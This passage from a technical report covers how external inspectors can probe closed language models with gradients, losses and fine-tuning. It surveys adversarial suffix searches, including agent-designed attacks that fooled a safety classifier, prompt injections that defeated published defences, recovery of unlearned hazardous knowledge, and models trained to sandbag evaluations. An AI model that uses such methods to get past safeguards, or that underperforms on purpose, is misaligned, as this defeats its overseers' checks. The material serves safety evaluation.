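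Sampling more replies, which an inspector can do without special access, can also help more than improving the prompt. A standard GCG attack generates a single reply at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) shifted some of the computation in existing attacks from searching to sampling. Success rates rose by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation, and in some cases reaching the same success rate took about 100 times less. They also found that many common ways of optimising a prompt barely changed how harmful the replies were.

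### Gradient searches designed by AI agents

The strongest evidence for gradients comes from *Claudini* (2026), which describes attacks designed by AI agents. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published methods. In each round it wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to plan the next one. It mostly recombined existing ideas. For example, one of its best methods merged MAC's running average of gradients with TAO-Attack's ranking of swaps by direction.

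The agent's first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, the best earlier method made the model wrongly approve 47.5%, and the agent's best method made it wrongly approve 80%. MAC and TAO-Attack reached 40% and 30% on their own.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-weight model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. An attack succeeded if the model gave a fixed, harmless reply instead of the one the user had asked for. Methods that agents had developed on other models succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

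These results show that gradient methods could be improved a lot, but they don't measure the gain over querying. Only four of the 33 earlier methods are classed as gradient-free, and the best earlier method in each test used gradients. Nasr and colleagues had also broken the same SecAlign defence 96% of the time with their text-based search, although in a different test with a different goal. Agents might also improve query-only attacks just as much.

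*Claudini* includes one comparison of gradient-based and gradient-free methods at equal computation, on a task unrelated to refusals. Each method had to find 15 tokens that made a model produce a given sequence of 10 random tokens. Averaged over five models, GCG's final loss was 4.43, compared with 12.33 for PRS without its template and 13.01 for RAILS.

If Llama 2 gave each of its 32,000 tokens the same probability, its loss would be $\log 32{,}000$, or 10.4. PRS ended at 9.8 and RAILS at 11.1, so neither did much better than uniform guessing. GCG ended at 4.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.6% for each correct token, compared with 0.003% under uniform guessing.

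The gradient made no difference when Nurlanov and colleagues tested refusals on Llama 2, but it made a very large difference when the target was a random sequence. This is probably because many different suffixes can lead a model to comply, so random draws often include a useful swap, while very few swaps bring a model closer to ten particular random tokens, so random draws almost always miss them. If this is right, gradients should help most when the inspector needs an exact output, or when training has removed most of the easy ways past a refusal.

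### How reassuring is a failed search?

If an inspector searches for an adversarial suffix and finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak. In the random-token task, a solution is known to exist, so a failed search must have been too weak. Fifteen tokens are enough to hold the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. GCG did not find a solution of that kind even with $10^{17}$ operations, about 250 times as many as it needed to reach half the requests in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test. Only one agent, GPT-5.5, found one, by putting the target tokens in the starting suffix.

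In the test on OpenAI's safeguard model, the best earlier gradient search succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests and the best new method on 32. An inspector using the earlier search would therefore have missed a working suffix for at least 13 requests.

Gradient searches have also made a published defence look safer than it was. Data Sentinel tries to detect prompt injections by checking whether text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Its designers reported that it caught almost all attacks, including those made with GCG. Nasr and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to write injections that got past it every time. These injections redefined the task in plain English, which GCG's token swaps are unlikely to produce.

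When a target is hard to reach, a failed gradient search is still stronger evidence that no suffix produces it than a failed random search, which would probably have failed even if such a suffix existed. An inspector can check how strong the evidence is by running the same search, with the same amount of computation, on a harmless target that some suffix is known to produce. If the search fails there too, its failure on a forbidden request is weak evidence. Even a search that passes this check covers only one kind of attack, so the inspector should also try attacks in ordinary language.

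### What can replace the gradient?

If a developer refuses to return gradients, an inspector may be able to use the loss alone. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fun-tuning* with Google's Gemini models, whose weights are secret. Google let customers fine-tune the models through an interface that reported the loss on their training examples. The researchers made the weight updates so small that the model barely changed, so they could use the interface to measure losses. They then searched for prompt injections by trying random token swaps and keeping the ones that lowered the loss.

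The reported loss included an unknown amount that varied with the input, so the swap with the lowest reported loss was usually among the better ones but not always the best. Even so, the injections succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. In April 2025 Google responded by setting a minimum size for the updates and making customers submit examples in groups of at least four, so that they could no longer match a loss to a single text. The study includes no gradient attack on Gemini, so we can't say how much better gradients would have done. But a developer who agrees to return exact losses on any text is offering a cleaner signal than the one Google restricted.

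Ciosek and colleagues also tested GCG with gradients predicted from the model's activations by a linear formula. On HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Random suffixes with no search succeeded 5.9% of the time. Success rates with predicted and exact gradients were similarly close on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-4B. Their version of GCG also generated suffixes 1.5 to 3 times faster with predicted gradients, though a standard search would speed up much less.

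Prediction doesn't help an inspector who can only query the model, though, because the formula needs the model's activations and some exact gradients. The result is more useful as evidence that GCG doesn't need precise gradients, so a developer could perhaps return rounded or slightly noisy ones without making the search much worse.

The inspector could also compute gradients on a surrogate, an open model of their own, and try the resulting suffixes on the hidden model. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B as the target, and the suffixes succeeded only 15% of the time. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. It is unclear which surrogate they used. They name Tulu3-8B-DPO, which is about as large as the target, in their description of the method, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is 16 times smaller, in their results. If they used the smaller one, a better surrogate might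 succeed much more often. Longer searches might also help, since these too ran for only ten steps.

Nurlanov and colleagues had more success using several surrogates at once. RAILS needs only losses, so unlike GCG it can combine models with different vocabularies. Its suffixes succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22% to GPT-4 Turbo. GCG with several surrogates had earlier achieved 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5%. The comparison favours RAILS because it could try up to 20 prompts per request. All three targets are also old models. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, though the longer ones worked better on the surrogate itself.

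Instead of relying on transfer alone, an inspector who can measure the hidden model's loss could use a surrogate's gradient to shortlist swaps and the hidden model's loss to choose among them. If GCG works as well with approximate gradients as Ciosek and colleagues' results suggest, a closely related surrogate's gradients might be good enough. For a new model with no close open relative, the surrogate's shortlist might be no better than a random one.

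### What gradients add to unlimited queries with log-probabilities

Suppose the developer already allows the inspector unlimited queries and returns log-probabilities. If these cover any reply the inspector writes, the inspector can measure the loss and run a random search like RAILS. The inspector can also sample many replies, train an attacker model on the results, and pay people to look for weaknesses. For ordinary refusals, adding gradients would probably reveal few new failures. It would not save much computation either, because GCG and the random search succeeded about equally often with the same number of evaluations.

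If the interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model has written itself, gradient access would be a much bigger improvement, but most of that improvement would come from the loss. An inspector in this position should first ask for losses on chosen texts, which the developer may also find easier to grant.

Gradients are most likely to be worth having when thousands of sampled replies, a well-trained attacker model and skilled people have all failed to break a model. The remaining weaknesses may then be rare enough that random swaps would miss them. Gradients are also most likely to be worth having when the inspector needs an exact output, such as a particular verdict from a safety filter. Gradient search can also show whether safety training has protected a model only against attacks in ordinary language, as it did with Qwen3-4B.

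These conclusions rest mostly on open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, several of them years old. The evidence would be much better if someone had an AI agent design a gradient attack and a loss-only attack, with equal computation for each, and ran both on the same well-defended model. An inspector could do this during an inspection to learn how much the gradients add for that model.

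## What does a successful or failed attack show about capability?

An attack success rate measures how often a model complied, not whether its answers were right. A model can agree to explain something dangerous without having the knowledge to do so correctly. An inspector therefore has to test separately whether someone can get past the model's refusals and whether the model has dangerous knowledge. A gradient search gives direct evidence about refusals, because the inspector can see the model comply. It gives weaker evidence about knowledge, because the search can miss knowledge the model has, or put the answer into the input and make the model appear to have knowledge it lacks.

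### Compliance without competence

A GCG search for a prompt that produces a compliant opening does not optimize the rest of the reply, whose quality depends on what the model has learned. A model that was not trained on a bakery's secret recipe can still begin "Sure, here is the recipe" and then give made-up quantities.

Automatic graders can give high scores to confident wrong answers. StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, scores replies from 0 to 1 on whether they are compliant, specific and convincing. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used it in *TAMPERBENCH* to measure how easily attackers can undo the safety training of 21 open models. When they tuned a fine-tuning attack only to raise this score, Qwen3-8B appeared very harmful, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lowered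 a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

That rule checks general ability, which a model can keep while knowing nothing about one dangerous subject. To test for knowledge of that subject, an inspector needs questions on it with known answers. The inspector also needs to check why answers were marked wrong. One model that its developers had trained to resist tampering scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the model it came from. Hossain and colleagues found that the first model lost 8 of those 27 points because it didn't give its answers in the requested format.

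### When the search supplies the answer

Scoring a gradient search against known answers creates another problem, called answer-forcing. The inspector has to give the search a target, and if that target is the correct answer, the search may find an input that makes the model output it even if the model lacks the capability being tested.

A suffix has plenty of room for answers. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries $\log_2 150{,}000$, or about 17.2 bits of information, and a four-way multiple-choice answer needs 2 bits. For a suffix of 20 tokens:

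$$20 \times 17.2 = 344 \text{ bits} = 172 \text{ four-way answers}$$

This is an upper limit, since the model would have to decode the suffix, and GCG could not force even ten random tokens in the *Claudini* test. But a search can also produce correct answers without encoding them in the suffix, by choosing the luckiest one it tries. Suppose a model knows nothing about ten four-way questions, and each new suffix reshuffles its guesses at random. A single step of GCG measures 512 suffixes, and the chance that at least one of them gets seven or more answers right is 83%. With 64 questions, the best of 512 suffixes would typically get about 27 right, or 42%, compared with an average of 25% from guessing.

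Soft prompts make the problem much worse. A soft token of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a real token. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that a search can exploit this capacity. They were testing unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Earlier researchers had used soft prompts to make unlearned models produce the supposedly deleted facts, and concluded that unlearning didn't work.

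Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test on facts about invented writers, optimising a separate soft prompt for each question. As a control, they ran the same search on a model that had never seen the facts. On average, Llama 2 7B needed 3.07 soft tokens to produce a correct answer if it had never seen the facts, 2.95 if it had trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 if it had trained on them and then unlearned them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Because the search worked about as well on a model that had never seen the facts, its success on the unlearned models did not show whether those models still knew them.

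They also used soft prompts to force strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. One soft token was enough to force 150 characters, and ten forced more than 400. They suggest, but did not test, that attacks with real tokens, such as GCG, might suit audits better because these attacks are weaker at forcing text.

### One suffix for every question

Testers can search for a single suffix that raises the score on many questions, then score the model on questions left out of the search. The suffix can't contain the answers to those questions. If the earlier gains came only from lucky guesses, the score on the new questions falls back to 25%.

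The set of new questions has to be large. On 100 four-choice questions, a model that guesses will score between about 17% and 33% in 95% of tests. On 1,000 questions, the range is 22% to 28%.

A higher score on new questions still doesn't prove that the suffix recovered hidden knowledge. The suffix might instead have made the model follow the answer format more reliably, or favour longer options in a test where those are more often correct. The inspector can estimate these effects by running the same search on a comparison model that lacks the knowledge, as Chen and colleagues did, and on one that has the knowledge and doesn't hide it.

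### How much suppressed knowledge each attack recovers

Che, Casper and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured the suppressed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each.

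They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input text: GCG, AutoPrompt, a version of PAIR that writes suffixes, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, which searches for tokens using the model's probabilities instead of gradients.

The other six are "tampering" attacks, which change the model's activations or its weights. Two leave the weights unchanged, so an inspector with gradient access could use them if the interface accepts changed embeddings and activations. One of these adds optimised numbers to the embeddings of a fixed sentence that introduces the questions, and the other does the same to the activations at the fifth layer. The remaining four attacks change the weights. One prunes the 15% of weights that matter least by a standard measure, and the other three fine-tune the model, one of them on ordinary Wikipedia text.

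Che and colleagues ruled out answer-forcing by requiring every attack to work for all questions at once. They built the input, embedding and activation attacks with 64 questions they had set aside. For each unlearning method, the table shows the WMDP-Bio accuracy of the version that lost the most biology knowledge for the least damage to other abilities. The last column is that version's score, out of 1, on a conversation test.

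| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
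| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

RMU, for example, trains a model to produce scrambled activations when it reads dangerous text. This lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, which is close to guessing. The best input attack raised accuracy to 0.34, recovering 8 of the 44 points lost, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.57, recovering 31. For five of the eight methods, the best input attack gained no more than 2 points. An inspector who relied on that attack would have concluded that those five models had lost the knowledge, and would have been badly wrong about four of them. The fifth, trained with TAR, could barely hold a conversation.

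The first row serves as a control. The best input attack added 5 points even to the original model, which had nothing suppressed. A gain of that size on an unlearned model might therefore come from better prompting in general.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient search because Che and colleagues ran GCG for only 10 to 50 steps, whereas 500 is standard. A longer search might have recovered more. But even the shortest GCG run used more computation than the embedding and activation attacks, which took 600 forward and 600 backward passes each.

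### What an inspector loses without fine-tuning

Most of the recovered knowledge in the table came from fine-tuning, which gradient access does not allow. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat a secret input attack contributed by the UK AI Security Institute.

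One of the fine-tuning runs took a single training step on 64 extracts from biology papers, chosen because they were not hazardous, and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but this little harmless text could hardly have taught it the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) argues that evaluators should fine-tune closed models too, even though ordinary users can't change those weights. If fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much capability as any prompt, its result is a cautious estimate of what a user might one day obtain with a prompt that nobody has found yet. The pattern is empirical, though, and all 65 models came from one small model.

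Attacks that leave the weights unchanged can help predict how vulnerable a model is to other attacks. Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to the embedding and activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to the input attacks, which they treated as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented. They also tried to predict the worst result from any input attack using only three attacks, and tested the predictions on unlearning methods left out of the fitting. The set with the smallest error was BEAST, PAIR and the embedding attack, none of which changes the weights. Several sets that included fine-tuning did almost as well.

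This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the 65 models include many versions of the same few and so are not independent. For the secret attack, the correlations were weaker, and the two that held up best came from pruning and from fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, both of which change the weights. On a different biology test, most of the tampering attacks predicted little. Hossain and colleagues, who studied refusals instead of suppressed knowledge, found that on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, an embedding attack did much less damage than fine-tuning. An inspector limited to attacks that leave the weights unchanged can learn something about which of two models is more fragile, but will probably underestimate how much knowledge either one contains.

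The parameter gradient might narrow the gap. It predicts the effect of a small training step without taking the step. If $g_d$ is the parameter gradient on a demonstration, $g_q$ the gradient on a test question with its correct answer, and $\eta$ the size of the step, then

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

In the tea-and-coffee model, where the demonstration and the question are the same, this formula predicts that a step of 0.1 will lower the loss by 0.43, and the actual drop was 0.39. The developer's machine could return only the predicted drop for each question, without revealing either gradient. But the formula covers only one small step, while some of the fine-tuning runs took 50 steps, and none of these studies tried it. If the developer allows it, fine-tuning a temporary copy on the developer's own machines and then deleting it would be a much better test.

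### Models that underperform on purpose

In the cases so far, training meant to remove knowledge unintentionally hid it. A developer facing a foreign inspection might instead train a model to do badly on the inspector's tests, which is one form of sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to see whether testers could catch this. One team prepared five models, of which three were honest and two deliberately underperformed on some tasks. The organisers could switch off the underperformance to confirm the models' true ability. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

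In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. They classified only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three honest models and clearing one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Training corrected two of their mistakes, but they also changed their minds about the sandbagger they had caught earlier.

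The change from one to two means little with only five models. The effect of training on the scores is more informative. When the testers fine-tuned a model on a single correct demonstration of a task, written by a stronger model, it regained full performance on that task. This worked on the first sandbagger. The testers ran out of time to try it on the second, but the researchers later confirmed that it worked there too. Training on one task did not reliably restore performance on others, so an inspector would need a demonstration for each ability they wanted to measure.

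One demonstration can't contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, so answer-forcing is usually not a concern. The one exception was a task based on noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves. Most models, including honest ones, rose to nearly 100% on it.

Honest models sometimes improved on ordinary tasks too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. A sandbagging model gained 35 points on a task where it had deliberately underperformed by only 13. A jump in accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, and its size doesn't measure how much they hid. This matters if the inspector has to decide whether the developer cheated, but less if the inspector only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because the higher score is the relevant one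 either way.

The contest does not show how far gradients would help without training. The first phase allowed neither gradients nor training, and the testers did not run a gradient search over inputs in the second phase. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their sandbagging models may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to underperform.

### Why a search can fail

An inspector cannot safely conclude that a model lacks knowledge because an attack failed to raise its score. In tests on unlearned models, the best of five input attacks raised RR's accuracy only from 0.26 to 0.28, but tampering raised it to 0.66. Five failed input attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when one fails the others probably will too. Che and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between the success rates of different input attacks.

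A search may also be too weak, as in the random-token task. Even a strong search will fail if the gradient doesn't point towards a better input, a problem called gradient masking that researchers learned about from image classifiers.

A classifier can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and many researchers have proposed defences against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Pictures that fooled the classifiers still existed, and new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

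An example with one variable shows how this happens. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the loss on the reply the inspector wants is

$$L(x) = (x-3)^2$$

At $x = 0.2$ the slope is −5.6, so the search moves $x$ upwards and soon reaches 3, where the loss is 0. If the system instead rounds $x$ to the nearest whole number before the model sees it, the model receives 0 at both $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.3$, and the loss is 9 in both cases. The slope at $x = 0.2$ is now zero, so the search stays where it is. The inspector might conclude that no input works, even though $x = 3$ still gives a loss of 0.

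The developer has returned the true gradient here. It just contains no useful information.

Athalye and colleagues get around this by rounding in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. At $x = 0.2$ the model still receives 0, but the search uses the slope of the original curve at 0, which is −6. Each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from $x$, which moves it to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.6. After eight steps it reaches 2.6, which rounds to 3. The slopes are slightly wrong but point in the right direction. An inspector could do this only if the interface allows a substitute backward pass or returns the gradient just after the rounding.

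Rounding is an example of shattered gradients, where an operation makes the gradient missing or wrong. Gradients can also be random because the system changes each input at random before processing it, in which case the inspector can average over many runs. In very long calculations, gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, and the inspector can address this by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable. All of these problems can arise unintentionally. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. Randomness was part of the problem in the defence it examines, and the loss became much smoother once the researchers switched the randomness off.

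If masking makes the gradient zero, a soft-prompt search would stop, because it depends entirely on the gradient. GCG would turn into a random search, because it still measures the true loss of every candidate. Random search did about as well on Llama 2's refusals. A gradient that points the wrong way would be worse for GCG, because its shortlists would leave out the best tokens.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. Random sampling may find a working input where the gradient search found none, or gradient-free attacks may beat gradient-based ones. The second sign is hard to interpret on language models, because gradient-free attacks often win there for other reasons. A more useful sign is an attack that fails even when the attacker can change the input without limit. It should always succeed under that condition, so a failure means something is wrong with the attack.

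An inspector can use soft prompts to check the gradients. Chen and colleagues could force a model to output almost anything with a few soft tokens, so a forced answer is not evidence that the model knows it. For the same reason, an inspector with correct gradients should be able to force a harmless random string. Some starting points failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but no string needed more than ten restarts. If the search keeps failing after that many, the inspector should suspect the gradients, or the interface that returns them, before drawing any conclusion about what the model knows.

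## What does the loss on hazardous texts show about capability?

An inspector can measure how well a model predicts texts that contain dangerous knowledge, instead of trying to make the model reveal that knowledge. The inspector assembles a hazardous reference corpus, a fixed set of texts on a dangerous subject, and the developer's machine returns the model's loss on each one. The model can't refuse because it doesn't generate any text. The test needs log-probabilities for these texts but no gradients. The main difficulty is interpreting the losses.

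### Perplexity and bits per byte

Many studies report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 0.69, for example, gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Loss and perplexity are both averages per token, so they can't fairly compare models that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same passage of 1,200 bytes, which is about 1,200 characters of plain English:

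| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 300 | 240 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 600 | 576 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model B looks worse per token, but its tokens are longer, so it makes fewer predictions. Its total loss is lower by 24, which means that it gives the whole passage about 26 billion times the probability that A does. Bits per byte allows for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text:

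$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{n L}{N \log 2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $N$ is the number of bytes, and dividing by $\log 2$ (0.693) converts the loss to bits. The result also measures compression. A program using B's probabilities could store the passage in about 831 bits, compared with 866 for A and 9,600 for an ordinary text file.

The inspector and the developer also have to agree on how to score a text. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that several earlier studies had left out the token that marks the start of a text, and so compared the probabilities of slightly different sequences. The amount of preceding text also affects the score, because a model predicts better when it can see more of the document.

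### Does a lower loss mean greater ability?

The best-known evidence that a model's loss reflects its capability concerns ordinary subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies during training and tested them on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the correlation between loss and score was −0.99.

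Scores on four harder tests, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, instead stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. A model can therefore get steadily better at predicting text for a long time without getting better at a difficult task. The figure of 2.2 can't be used as a threshold for other models, because it is a loss per token, measured with one tokenizer on one mixture of training text.

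Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured bits per character for 31 open models on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. The models came from different organisations and had different tokenizers and training data. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.93 with the average score on 12 benchmarks, and a straight line predicted that average to within about 3 percentage points. The relationship was much weaker when the texts didn't match the task, such as when they used web pages to predict mathematics scores, so an inspector needs texts on the dangerous subject itself.

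Later work is less encouraging about individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores change as loss falls. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more favourable result by Mayilvahanan and others, who found that loss corresponds to ability even when the model size, architecture or tokenizer changes, provided the training data stays the same.

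A foreign inspector can't rely on that condition, because the developer's training data is probably secret and different from that of any model available for comparison. Huang and colleagues found a strong relationship across models with different data, but for broad areas such as coding. A single dangerous subject is more like one of Lourie and colleagues' individual tasks, so a prediction from the loss could be very inaccurate.

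### Losses on dangerous subjects

Several recent studies have measured loss on dangerous subjects, or on stand-ins for them. Most tested whether developers can keep a model from learning a subject by leaving it out of the training data. These studies help an inspector because the researchers know which models lack the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights while filtering out individual medical tokens, and measured the loss on medical papers, with biology papers and general academic papers as controls. The largest filtered model predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

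Results on other tests were consistent with the loss. The filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, and their free answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford added these tests because one version of their filtering stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens, so loss is biased toward showing that the filtering worked.

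Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured loss on texts closer to dangerous material, including papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They expressed each loss as an amount of computation, because a difference of 0.1 is hard to interpret and may take much more training to achieve on one subject than on another. They tracked an ordinary model's loss during training and found the point where it matched the tested model's loss. If that point came 65% of the way through training, the compute ratio was 0.65. An inspector could use this measure only with a comparison model whose training record is available.

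Researchers have measured loss on pathogens directly, but in models that read biological sequences instead of language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of proteins. In a model with 650 million weights, leaving all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 and changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.006, so the filtered model was worse on viruses specifically. But Maiwald and colleagues warn that nobody has a way to convert such a change into an amount of biological risk.

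The language-model studies use published research, most of which isn't dangerous. None of these studies compares a general language model's loss on hazardous documents with how much the model could help someone, so most of the evidence that a low loss on such documents indicates dangerous ability still comes from benign subjects.

### Why an average can hide missing knowledge

Most of the tokens in a technical text are ordinary words, which any good model predicts well. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens, of which only three carry the crucial details. One model gives each of the three a probability of 0.5, and another gives each a probability of 0.01. If they are otherwise identical, the difference in their average loss is

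$$\frac{3 \times \log(0.5/0.01)}{300} = 0.039$$

This raises perplexity by only 4%. A slightly better grasp of academic prose could easily cancel it out.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) contains a real example. They studied quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely, and asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words. For some of the models, they also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Severe quantisation raised the perplexity of two of these models by almost the same amount, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of the definitions it had originally got right and the second lost 43.6%.

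Perplexity still indicated overall damage. Across nine sets of quantised models, larger rises in perplexity went with larger losses of definitions (rank correlation 0.96). But perplexity couldn't show how many definitions a particular model had lost. Texts that used the rare words might have worked better than Wikipedia articles, which is another reason to choose the corpus carefully.

The average can also hide differences within the corpus. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, which has 3 billion weights, the retrovirus family alone accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss on viral proteins. Across their models, most of the effect was on viruses that infect humans but are not on the list of pathogens of concern. An inspector who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that filtering had reduced the model's knowledge of the most dangerous pathogens as much as its knowledge of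 viruses overall.

An inspector should therefore ask for the log-probability of every token, which the developer's machine has to calculate anyway. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that predicts task scores from token-level probabilities and the model's earlier scores, because the average loss discards too much information. Even without such a method, experts could mark before the test which tokens carry technical content, and the inspector could report the loss on those tokens separately.

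### Easy texts, familiar texts and novel texts

A model can predict a text well because it has memorised that text. If the text is dangerous, the model might reproduce it for someone who asks for help, which would be dangerous too. But the model might be unable to answer a question that the text doesn't cover, so a low loss on one memorised document is weak evidence that the model knows the rest of the subject.

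Huang and colleagues checked for memorisation by measuring the loss on the 20% of tokens in each text that a model gave the lowest probabilities. Even a capable model should give some tokens in a new text a low probability, so an unusually low loss on these tokens suggests that the model was trained on the text. They found this pattern in the Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and left those models out of the mathematics comparison.

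Repetition also lowers the loss. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) found a lower median perplexity for DNA sequences that didn't reproduce training data (1.008) than for those that did (1.079), because repetitive sequences are the easiest to predict. A corpus full of standard tables or safety notices could have a low loss for the same reason.

Conversely, a high loss can come from the text itself. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measured perplexity on more than two million papers published after the models were trained. Papers that experts considered surprising had higher perplexity on average. Different models ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.93, so most of the variation came from the papers rather than from differences between the models. An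 inspector can learn more by comparing several models' losses on the same texts than by checking whether one model's loss is high or low.

### When training changes the loss but not the knowledge

Inspectors will often test chatbots, but most of the evidence above comes from base models, which have been trained only to predict general text. Huang and colleagues left out chat models because chat training teaches a model to predict replies to users rather than general text. Chat training may therefore raise a model's loss on a technical paper even if the model has forgotten nothing.

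After chat training, a model may refuse to write hazardous text while still predicting it well, so its loss is better evidence of what it has learned than of how it will behave. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends perplexity as a check on what a model might write, since a model that gives a high probability to text from an extremist forum is also likely to produce similar text. This common argument is reasonable for a base model but weaker for a chat model. The inspector should ask for losses from both the chat model and the base model it came from.

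A developer can also raise the loss on purpose. The unlearning method GradDiff directly trains a model to predict chosen texts badly, but the tampering attacks recovered most of the knowledge GradDiff had seemed to remove.

The loss can even be high when the knowledge is easy to find inside the model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Its output probabilities were almost useless for predicting how mutations affect such viruses. But a simple linear formula applied to its activations predicted the effects about as well as a model trained on data that included the viruses. Wei and colleagues did this without changing any weights, but they had to read the activations, which an inspector who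 receives only losses can't do.

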